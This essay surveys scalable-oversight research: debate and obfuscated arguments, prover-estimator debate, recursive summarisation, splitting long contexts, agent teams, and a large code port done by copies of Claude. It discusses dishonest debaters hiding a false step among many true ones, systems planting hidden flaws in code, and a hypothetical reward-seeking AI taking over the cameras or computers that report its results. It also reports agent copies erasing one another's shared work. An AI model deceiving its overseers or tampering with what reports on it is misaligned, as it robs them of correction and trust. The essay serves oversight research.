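*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system writes a large change to a program, and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer disputes one step, which relies on a library of existing code, and the first system cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live program uses a different version of the library.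 The human judging the dispute then only has to look up the version and doesn't need to understand the rest of the program.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, compared debate with a tree of copies. In a debate, two models each propose an answer and then offer critiques, without anyone handing out all the subtasks. If every claim rests on ten others and the argument is six levels deep, there are a million claims at the bottom, and a debate reaches only one of them.

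The judge needs to check only one claim if the debaters always know where to look. The original proof of what debate can achieve assumed that debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater can find any mistake, but real debaters can't always do that.

### One false step among 1,024

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happened when people debated physics problems. The judges came from an online recruitment service, and the first ones were often careless. Barnes and Christiano then accepted only people who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly. Judges also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate problems would still be hard for them.

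Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning was most convenient. With AI debaters, the opponent can question a copy of the system saved when it made the statement, which doesn't know how the debate has gone since. People can't be copied, so the researchers brought in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement.

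A dishonest debater can split a false claim into many plausible steps, only a few of which are wrong, without either debater knowing which ones. The researchers who called this problem "obfuscated arguments" had no remedy for it.

Suppose the false claim is that a flood barrier is high enough. The honest debater knows it is false because he has worked on dozens of similar barriers. The dishonest debater picks a related statement that seems about 50% likely, for example that the worst flood in the past 200 years stayed below five metres. She then makes two claims:

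1. The worst flood stayed below five metres.
2. If the worst flood stayed below five metres, the barrier is high enough.

In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if the flood stayed below five metres, claim 2 is false, and if it didn't, claim 1 is false. Exactly one of them is false, and someone who doesn't know how high the flood rose can't tell which.

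Barnes and Christiano show that, with a slightly more elaborate construction, the dishonest debater can keep splitting every true statement into two true ones and every false statement into one true and one false. After ten rounds, her argument ends in 2^10 = 1,024 statements, exactly one of which is false.

At each split, the honest debater has to guess which half contains the mistake. He guesses right all ten times in one debate out of 1,024. In every other debate, the judge examines a true statement and sides with the dishonest debater. To have a 95% chance of finding the mistake, the judge would have to check 973 of the 1,024 statements, so the debate would save almost no work.

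The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments. An honest debater might present a sound argument with 1,024 true statements, and a dishonest opponent could object that it must contain a mistake, although she can't say where. The judge would hear the same objection to a false argument, so she can't reject the false argument on that basis without also rejecting the sound one.

An expert can know that a conclusion is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano explain that experts often know things through experience and concepts that a layperson lacks, while the argument in a debate has to consist of steps a layperson can check. The expert's reasons may have nothing to do with most of those steps. The honest debater in the example knows how barriers behave but has never studied the flood records.

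A sound argument can be hard to defend for the same reason. Debaters had written out less than half of two honest physics arguments, and each already contained about 30 claims. Their largest disagreement about any claim at the bottom was whether it was 96% or almost 100% likely, which is hard for a layperson to judge. The difference matters because 30 independent claims that are each 96% likely have only a 29% chance of all being true.

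One commenter suggested having both debaters write out their whole argument first, so that each could quote the other's unsupported steps. A reply from Barnes and Christiano's side agreed that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write out in full. Another commenter proposed a debate about whether an argument looks obfuscated. The reply was that an expert who has solved many physics problems may recognise an obfuscated argument by intuition but be unable to explain this to the judge.

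Random checks work when an argument is robust. Suppose a conclusion can be false only if at least 100 of its 1,000 supporting statements are false. If the conclusion is false, checking 29 statements at random gives a 95% chance of finding a false one. Arguments are harder to check this way when a single mistake can change the conclusion.

This is a problem for HCH as well as for debate. A reply under Barnes and Christiano's post describes the equivalent for amplification, a split that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. A tree with such a split and a wrong answer can look the same as one with a good split and a right answer, unless someone goes through the whole tree.

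### Giving probabilities instead of finding the mistake

In the prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the honest debater no longer has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, makes a claim and splits it into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the subclaims are to be true, including how the truth of one depends on the others. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She splits that subclaim, and they continue until a human judges the last one.

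Suppose Alice is the dishonest debater in the same argument with 1,024 statements. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0%. He says that exactly one of its two subclaims is false and that each has a 50% chance of being true. This is consistent with his first answer, because the main claim needs both to be true. Whichever subclaim Alice picks, he gives each of its two parts a 75% chance, then 87.5% at the next level, and so on up to 99.9% at the bottom.

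The human almost always finds that the last statement is true, but Bob has already put its probability at 99.9%. If Alice claims that this is too low, she gains 1/1,024 of a point in 1,023 cases out of 1,024 and loses almost a whole point in the remaining case, so on average she gains nothing. Bob has defended himself without knowing where the mistake was.

The scoring also has to catch a dishonest Bob. Let *d* be the number of times that Alice and Bob split a claim, and count the rounds down from *d* to 0. In round *k*, Alice receives

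*a* × (*M* − *p*) / *ρ*^*k*

and Bob loses the same amount. Here *p* is the probability that Bob gave the current claim in the previous round, and *a* is 1 if Alice says it is too low, −1 if she says it is too high, and 0 if she says it is about right. *M* is 1 or 0, depending on whether the claim comes out true when a computer draws the truth of its subclaims at random from Bob's new probabilities. In the last round, the human's judgement takes the place of *M*. Alice also gets a small reward at the start, *ρ*^−(*d*+1), if her answer to the original question matches a random draw from Bob's first probability.

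If Bob lies about the main claim, he has to keep lying to stay consistent, and the human will contradict him at the end. If he switches to the truth earlier, his new probabilities no longer fit his old ones, and Alice profits from the difference. The rewards grow by a factor of *ρ* each round, so her gain from catching him outweighs anything she lost before.

### What the guarantee requires

The number *ρ* measures how fragile an argument is. Suppose that each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of having the wrong truth value. A split is *ρ*-stable if, for every *ε* and however the errors are related,

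P(the main claim comes out wrong) ≤ *ρ* × *ε*.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If 200 of 300 studies did, someone would have to overturn a quarter of those 200, or 50 studies, to make the claim false. The split is therefore stable with *ρ* = 4.

An honest Alice can guarantee herself an average reward of at least *ρ*^−(*d*+1), so trainers need on the order of *ρ*^*d* debates before they get a useful signal. The table applies this to an argument with six levels and ten subclaims per claim, all true.

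| Subclaims that must be wrong to overturn a claim | *ρ* | *ρ*^6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 5 | 15,625 |
| 5 | 2 | 64 |

The argument has a million statements at the bottom. If one mistake can overturn a claim, the method has no advantage over checking statements at random, but if it takes five, 64 is a very large improvement.

When Alice is dishonest, Bob needs only somewhat more computation than she does to keep her average reward low, even if her argument is unstable. An unstable argument can still deprive an honest Alice of a reward she deserved. If Alice also knows the answers to her own subclaims, she answers almost every question correctly at equilibrium, where she commits to the best strategy she can, anticipating that Bob will respond as well as he can. If training fails, her average reward falls below a known threshold, so the trainers can tell.

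The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but its procedure for constructing him needs the true answers at every step, which nobody has. The computation he needs also grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten. In practice, Alice would have to split claims into only a few parts at a time, and training would have to find Bob.

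The original 2025 version had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 revision lists them among its six authors.

### Which obfuscated arguments remain?

Some true claims can be supported only by arguments that a single mistake would overturn. Suppose a flood barrier has 50 gates and fails if any one of them doesn't close. An honest engineer who argues that it will hold has to show that every gate will close. She may be right about all 50, but her argument has the same form as an obfuscated one, and Alice would earn very little for making it.

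For this reason, Barnes didn't think the new method should much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. In the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), she praised the technical work but wrote that it doesn't solve the examples in her original post. She had always seen the difficulty as distinguishing sound arguments from obfuscated ones. Someone who rejects every argument that might be obfuscated can avoid being fooled, but will reject sound arguments too.

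This criticism seems right, and the method's designers largely agree, saying it is unclear how many questions have stable arguments. They proved that a stable argument exists whenever there are enough independent pieces of evidence, but people may not be able to tell whether evidence is independent. For example, three reports might all give the worst flood as 4.8 metres because they used a reading from the same faulty gauge.

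Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest treating mathematical claims separately. A proof can depend on every step, but a computer can check it if the debaters write it in a formal language such as Lean. The method would then have to handle only claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This division would be useful, but the 50 gates fit neither category, because no formal proof can show that a motor will start.

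Barnes saw two ways the remaining problem might be manageable. First, obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because honest debaters can usually find a robust argument. She thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her experiments had used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Second, someone might design a debate that reveals whether the debaters would recognise a mistake if there were one. For example, a mathematician can often see quickly whether a lemma is sound, so her failure to find a mistake in one is much better evidence that it has none than her failure to factor a 600-digit number is that it has no factors.

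The guarantee also assumes that Alice and Bob are about equally capable. A commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the mistake is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that Alice shouldn't be able to hide things from Bob if they are similar and he can see what she sees, but that this doesn't hold if Alice is a much stronger model. Another commenter pointed out that people might have a consistent bias, such as doubting every claim with a negative tone, which Alice could exploit. Irving called this a big issue. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* accordingly lists both good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate still needs.

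### Tests of debate

In the 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, debate helped people judge answers about stories they couldn't read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that debates between language models, judged by another language model, have also shown some positive signs.

We can learn little about obfuscated arguments from these results, because a story is short enough for an honest expert to know all of it, and he can usually answer a false claim with a quotation. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving wrote that experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wanted researchers to ask whether judges get the right answer with very high reliability, instead of whether debate beats an alternative by a statistically significant margin. The 84% accuracy that Michael and colleagues found is low by her standard, because a supervisor who is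 wrong about one time in six can't safely approve important decisions.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play Alice and Bob, using multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a set of reading tests with passages that are often several thousand words long. Both players started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, and more capable models judged the final claims. They trained Bob after every batch of debates and Alice after every fifth batch, so that Bob could adapt to her current strategy.

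Guan and Hou report that debate consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. The models either exploited weaknesses in Bob's estimates or settled into strategies that conveyed no information. Guan and Hou conclude that an equilibrium can exist in theory even when the usual training methods can't reach it, and that the models' small size doesn't fully explain the failure.

The first conclusion is a reasonable warning, because the proof never showed that training would find a suitable Bob. The second is harder to accept because it rests on one model with about a billion parameters, which sometimes failed to state a valid probability. Guan and Hou also trained Bob to match the judges' verdicts rather than minimise Alice's reward, so their setup wasn't quite the game the theorem describes. Since the judges were more capable than the debaters, the experiment didn't test whether a weak judge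 can supervise strong debaters.

### Can weak agents catch a strong one?

Some researchers have tried to supervise AI systems without assuming that HCH gives good answers. In 2023, OpenAI announced a team that aimed to build an AI system that could do alignment research. Christiano compared the team's approach with his own in the comments on *Introducing Superalignment*, a LessWrong post about the announcement. Jan Leike, who worked on the project, favoured recursive reward modelling, in which people use AI assistants to evaluate the work of other AI systems and then train those systems on the evaluations.

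Both approaches split up tasks and train a series of more capable models. But Christiano wrote that the case for Leike's approach "doesn't depend on goodness of HCH". It depends instead on claims about attack and defence between teams of weak agents and strong agents. If a strong system writes a program with a hidden flaw, the approach needs a team of weaker systems to find the flaw before anyone runs the program. The team doesn't have to write the program, or answer every question about it as well as a wise person with unlimited time would.

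In the same discussion, a member of the OpenAI team described the contest slightly differently, as a capable system trying to get malicious code past a motivated human helped by a similarly capable system. The difference matters because the guarantee for prover-estimator debate also assumes that the two sides are about equal, and does not cover a weak team facing a strong opponent. But a system that deliberately plants a flaw knows where it is, unlike the dishonest debater with 1,024 statements, so a similar system might be able to guess where to look.

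Christiano was describing Leike's approach, which he had not adopted himself. He agreed with many of Leike's points but was more worried about letting AI systems act and then judging the results. A system rewarded for good results might get a higher reward by taking control of the cameras or computers that report those results. He preferred to have people evaluate a proposed action before anyone carries it out.

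He also acknowledged the drawback of doing so. AI systems will learn things about the consequences of their actions that their overseers don't know, and an overseer who has only the written plan may reject a good action or approve a bad one. To avoid these mistakes, she would need to know what the system knows about the plan, which HCH was supposed to make possible.

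## What happens when language models do the pieces?

In 2021, OpenAI researchers trained a language model to summarise whole novels, using feedback from people who had not read them. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike managed the project. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) describes the method as a form of iterated amplification in which a simple program, instead of a person, decides how to split the task.

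The model was a version of GPT-3 that could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, or about 1,500 words. The books in the training set averaged more than 100,000 words. The program cut each book into passages, and the model summarised each passage in roughly a fifth to a tenth of its length. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13 for the model to summarise again, and repeated this until one summary remained. Because a passage from the middle of a book makes little sense alone, the model also received as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit.

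To train the model, people wrote summaries for it to imitate and then repeatedly chose the better of two summaries it had produced. They compared each summary only with the text the model had received, which at the higher levels consisted of other summaries. Reading a whole book for each judgement would have cost more than 50 times as much.

For the final test, the researchers took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, none of which the model had seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The best model received a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. People's summaries sometimes received these scores too, but on average the model's summaries were much worse.

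Many of the summaries read like lists of events. A version of the model trained only by imitation summarised Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* nine times. The best-rated summary introduces a woman called Laura who has breast cancer, then moves on to American policy in the Middle East without explaining who she is.

Other mistakes came from missing context. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, as the rest of the chapter makes clear. The model had only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worried about themes that build up through small details, such as a growing resentment. Each detail may be too minor for a chapter summary, so the theme is left out of the summary of the whole book.

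Ratings for whole books were lower than ratings for any separate step, which the researchers attributed to errors accumulating on the way up the tree. More training at the higher levels didn't fix this. A model trained only on the first part of each tree did about as well as one trained on the full tree, and the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it.

Some of this was surely due to GPT-3, which was a weak model by current standards. The experiment can't show how much, because the researchers had no model that could read a whole book, so they had nothing to compare the tree with.

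### When the whole book fits

GPT-5 accepts 272,000 tokens, more than 130 times as many as that version of GPT-3, and some models accept a million. A 100,000-word novel takes up about 133,000 tokens, so it fits without being split. But *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) reports that models get worse as a text gets longer, even well within the limit, and that the decline starts at shorter lengths on harder tasks. Splitting can therefore still help if it hurts performance less than reading everything at once would.

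Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, divide the loss from splitting into three parts. The share of the best possible score that a split system keeps is

*T* × *C* × *M*.

*T* is the share of the best possible score that an ideal combiner could reach if every worker returned the best possible report on its piece. It is low when the pieces depend on one another. *C* is the share of *T* that the actual combiner reaches with those same reports, and *M* is the share of that result that remains with the workers' actual reports. Better workers can raise *M* but not *T*, because *T* already assumes the best possible reports. If *T*, *C* and *M* are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, multiplying them shows that the system reaches about 65% of the best possible score.

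Combining answers from separate pieces can lose the right one. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a list, and one worker has 2 and 8 while another has 3 and 9. If each returns the second-smallest number in its own piece, the combiner receives 8 and 9, but not 3, the right answer. Xu and colleagues had a language model plan the work from the question alone, and its plan had each worker return its two smallest numbers, which solves the problem.

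It did worse on a multiple-choice question about what people wear to a graduation. It instructed every worker to report only details about one of the four options, without saying which one. A worker that followed this instruction would leave out whatever its piece contained about the other three.

The researchers then tested several models on texts of 128,000 tokens, either whole or in pieces of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. The best piece size was picked after seeing the results, so the last two columns slightly overstate how well splitting works.

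| Task | Whole text | Pieces of 1,000 | Best pieces | Best size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the value stored under a key | 0.15 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 16,000 or 32,000 |
| Find, say, the fifth-smallest number | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 16,000 |
| Answer open questions | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 16,000 |
| Answer multiple-choice questions | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 4,000 |
| Summarise | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 8,000 |
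| Name a masked character in a script | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 64,000 |

Splitting helped on five of the six tasks, but on three of those the smallest pieces did worse than no splitting. On the number task, Llama with the list split into pieces also beat GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, which scored 0.33 with the whole list. But on the first task, GPT-4o scored 1.00 with the whole text, so using a stronger model made splitting unnecessary there.

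The masked-character task is the one that should worry supporters of HCH, because working out who is speaking requires knowing how the characters treat one another throughout the script. Splitting the script into small pieces lost most of the score, and no piece size beat using the whole text. Letting neighbouring pieces overlap by 1,000 tokens made no difference on this task. But Llama got only 18% right even with the full script, so it did poorly whether or not the script was split.

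Xu and colleagues also argue that splitting must work better than reading everything at once when a text is long enough. They define loss as minus the logarithm of the share of the score that a system keeps. If the loss of a model that reads everything grows with the square of the length, a text ten times as long multiplies it by 100. If each piece adds at most a fixed loss, the loss from splitting grows only tenfold. The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but critics of HCH doubt one of them, that the loss from dependence between pieces also grows no faster than the text. The experiments also used mostly models from 2024, and newer models can probably handle much longer texts before splitting helps.

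### Models that choose their own splits

In the system that Zhang and colleagues built, a model decides how to split a text. A program stores the text as a variable and gives the root model only the text's length, a short extract from the beginning and instructions for reaching the rest. The root then writes Python code to search the text, cut it up and send slices to other models with a question about each. It can also store their answers in variables. Like pointers in HCH, the variables let the root use the text and the answers without reading them in full.

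The researchers used GPT-5 at the root and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the slices. They tried four tasks: questions about computer code, questions that require facts from several of 1,000 documents, questions that depend on nearly every entry in a list, and questions that depend on nearly every pair of entries. Scores are out of 100.

| System | Code | Documents | List | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
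| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Root with stored text, no other models | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of further calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Up to two levels | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Up to three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On the first two tasks, most of the improvement came from storing the text outside the model, without having other models read any of it. GPT-5 scored zero on the documents because they were at least six million tokens long and did not fit in its context window. OpenCode, an ordinary programming assistant, scored 94.0 when it had them as a file.

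Further readers made a clear difference on the other two tasks. A root without them had to rely on keywords, whereas a root with them could ask them to read and label every line. On pairs, the score rose from 0.1 with GPT-5 alone to 76.0, even though the text was only 32,000 tokens long and fit easily in GPT-5's context. These pairs are probably easier than finding contradictions in a novel, because a reader can work out a meaningful label for each list entry separately, and ordinary code can then match the entries. Nobody can label page 12 of a novel without knowing which later page might contradict it.

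Deeper trees did not help every model. Qwen3-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, scored 48.0 on the list with one level of calls and 26.0 with two. Its code often contained syntax errors, and each additional level added more calls in which errors could occur.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the approach on long reasoning problems made of steps that depend on one another. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% when it could write code and call copies of itself, and 65.6% when the researchers also gave it hints on how to split the problems. The effect varied widely by subject. Without hints, writing code and calling copies raised the chess score from 36.6% to 93.0% but lowered the mathematics score from 26.0% to 5.6%. With hints, the mathematics score rose to 32.0%. Helpful splits therefore existed for the mathematics problems, but the model did badly when it had to find them itself, which is the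 gap Rafael Harth described between having a good split and finding one.

These roots are all less restricted than a person in HCH, because they can open any part of the text at any time. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a stricter design. When the model opens a subproblem, it sees only the text of that subproblem, and only the answer returns to the level above.

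### When do teams beat a single agent?

People want AI systems to do more than read. An agent is a language model that works in steps, uses tools such as a search engine, and reacts to the results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, and gave each arrangement about the same total budget.

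The study tested four kinds of team. In the first, agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without checking them. In the second, a coordinator handed out the work and checked the results. In the third, the agents discussed the task with one another. The fourth had both a coordinator and some discussion. The figures are the average share of tasks solved.

| Task | One agent | Team with coordinator | Best kind of team |
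|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | 0.631 | 0.631 |
| Office tasks | 0.629 | 0.621 | 0.664 |
| Searching the web | 0.318 | 0.319 | 0.347 |
| Fixing software | 0.522 | 0.506 | 0.511 |
| Command-line work | 0.344 | 0.278 | 0.350 |
| Planning in *Minecraft* | 0.568 | 0.282 | 0.346 |

Across all teams and tasks, the average change was −0.3%, but the extremes matter more. In financial analysis, one agent could read the news, another could read company filings and a third could look at operations, while the coordinator combined their findings. An agent working alone had to do each in turn and didn't get far with any.

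In *Minecraft*, a single agent built a diorite wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, moved the diorite into place and crafted the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe, a second check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third do the crafting. The agents' messages used up budget they needed for the task.

This is a test of efficiency, and HCH is allowed to be very inefficient. A team with a coordinator took 27.7 turns on average and a single agent took 7.2, so with equal budgets each team member could think less. A larger budget might have closed part of the gap. But the coordinator's mistake was to hand out work at all, since a sensible person in HCH would have built the wall herself instead of splitting it into three jobs.

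Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. They consider this their most reliable finding, and it fits the results for software and planning. It also suggests that teams will help with fewer of today's tasks as models improve. That matters less for HCH, which is meant for questions that a single worker can't answer. But teams don't always help when a single agent does poorly. One agent solved only 34% of the command-line tasks, and adding a coordinator made the results worse. The 45% figure is a rough guide at best, since the study covered only six sets of tasks and its formula explains about 37% of the variation in results on new data.

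The researchers report that separate agents "amplify" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a coordinator. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The share of failed tasks rose much less, from 53% with one agent to 63% with separate agents.

Larger teams also have to do more work to communicate. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how much text agents processed while building web applications. The amount per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents and then rose, while the total kept rising.

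### Half a million lines in 11 days

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used many copies of Anthropic's model Claude to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of code in 1,448 files. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that the translation would have taken a small team of engineers a year. He ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once.

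Sumner created Bun and works for its owner, Anthropic, so he has an interest in presenting this as a success. Willison (2026) provides some independent evidence. In July, he searched the copy of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code on his computer and found that it contained an unreleased version of Bun and the names of 563 Rust files.

Most of the work was translating one file at a time, but at first the files couldn't be translated independently. Rust requires programmers to settle when each piece of memory is in use, and the answer can depend on code in other files. Before any translation began, Sumner spent three hours working with Claude on a guide to which Zig patterns should become which Rust patterns. A separate workflow then went through the data structures in every file, traced how the program used them, and recorded the results in a table for all the translators. Sumner tried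 the process on three files before starting the rest.

For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes, and another fixed them. In one case, the new code freed memory that another part of the program would later use. Rust's compiler had accepted the code, but a reviewer that saw only the changed lines, and none of the translator's reasoning, found the problem.

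Two minutes into the full run, several copies interfered with one another's work by using commands that set aside or erased changes across the shared files. Sumner had to stop the run and forbid these commands. Copies in HCH can't do this kind of damage because they only exchange questions and answers.

### How much did the tests do?

Once Claude had translated all the files, none of the program worked. Further workflows fixed the compiler errors, then got Bun's individual commands to run, and finally went through the test suite until every test passed. The suite contains about a million checks of Bun's behavior. It is written in TypeScript, so Sumner could run the same tests on the Zig and Rust versions.

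The port would probably have failed without these tests. They let a computer check, as often as anyone liked, whether the new version behaved like the old Bun. A worker could try a correction and rerun the test to see whether it had helped. The programmers in Ought's relay, who left one faulty line in place through 41 turns, had no such check on the pieces of their program.

But the tests mostly checked the assembled program, so they can't explain why the separate translations were good enough to assemble. The old file helped by specifying exactly what the new one should do, and the shared guide and table supplied context from elsewhere. Sumner and his colleagues had also divided Bun into files years earlier, and he chose to keep that structure, so the workers started with a split that already worked, as in the million-step puzzle. Nobody has repeated the port without the tests, or without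 the guide, so we can't say how much each contributed.

The flood-barrier report has none of these advantages. There is no earlier, correct verdict to compare the new one with, and no test that fails when a reader overlooks the note on page 260. The port is good evidence that a large group of models can finish a huge job when someone has prepared the pieces and can check the result, but it is much weaker evidence about jobs where finding the pieces is most of the work.

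### Longer tasks, but the same overseers

The people in HCH work in short turns partly because nobody could record enough examples of a person thinking for a month. That reason has become weaker as models have learned to do longer tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task by how long a skilled person needs for it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about four minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put the length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that it can't reliably measure anything longer with its tasks.

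A model like this already knows calculus and doesn't need a day's work cut into 15-minute pieces. Designers who still split a task can use much larger pieces, and evidence from Xu and colleagues suggests that this should lose less context. But half of the attempts at the longest of these tasks still fail, so someone has to identify the failures.

The people who check the work have not become any faster. The translation of Bun added more than a million lines. At two seconds a line, one person would need about 556 hours, or 14 weeks of full-time work, just to read them. Sumner instead watched the workflows, read some of their output, and relied on reviewers and tests. The reviewers were copies of the model that wrote the code, so they may miss the same errors. Debate between models could direct a person to a single disputed line, but only if one of the models can find the flaw.

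Splitting up the work of checking is still attractive for oversight, even if one model can do the original task alone. Kim and colleagues found a mildly encouraging result in tests of web searches with a coordinator. For the models of all three companies they tested, teams with strong workers and a weaker coordinator did better than teams with a strong coordinator and weaker workers. Someone at the top of a tree may therefore get good results from helpers more capable than she is. But the workers in these tests were all trying to find the right answer, and an overseer can't assume that her helpers are.

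The people who trained OpenAI's summariser were overseers of this kind, and the passage from *Pride and Prejudice* shows the difficulty they faced. Someone judging the summary of that passage would have had much the same text as the model, and could easily have approved the summary with the marriage proposal in it. Someone one level up would have seen the proposal in a list of events. Because the tree keeps every step, she could have traced it back to the original passage, where she would have read that a man asked to marry the heroine.
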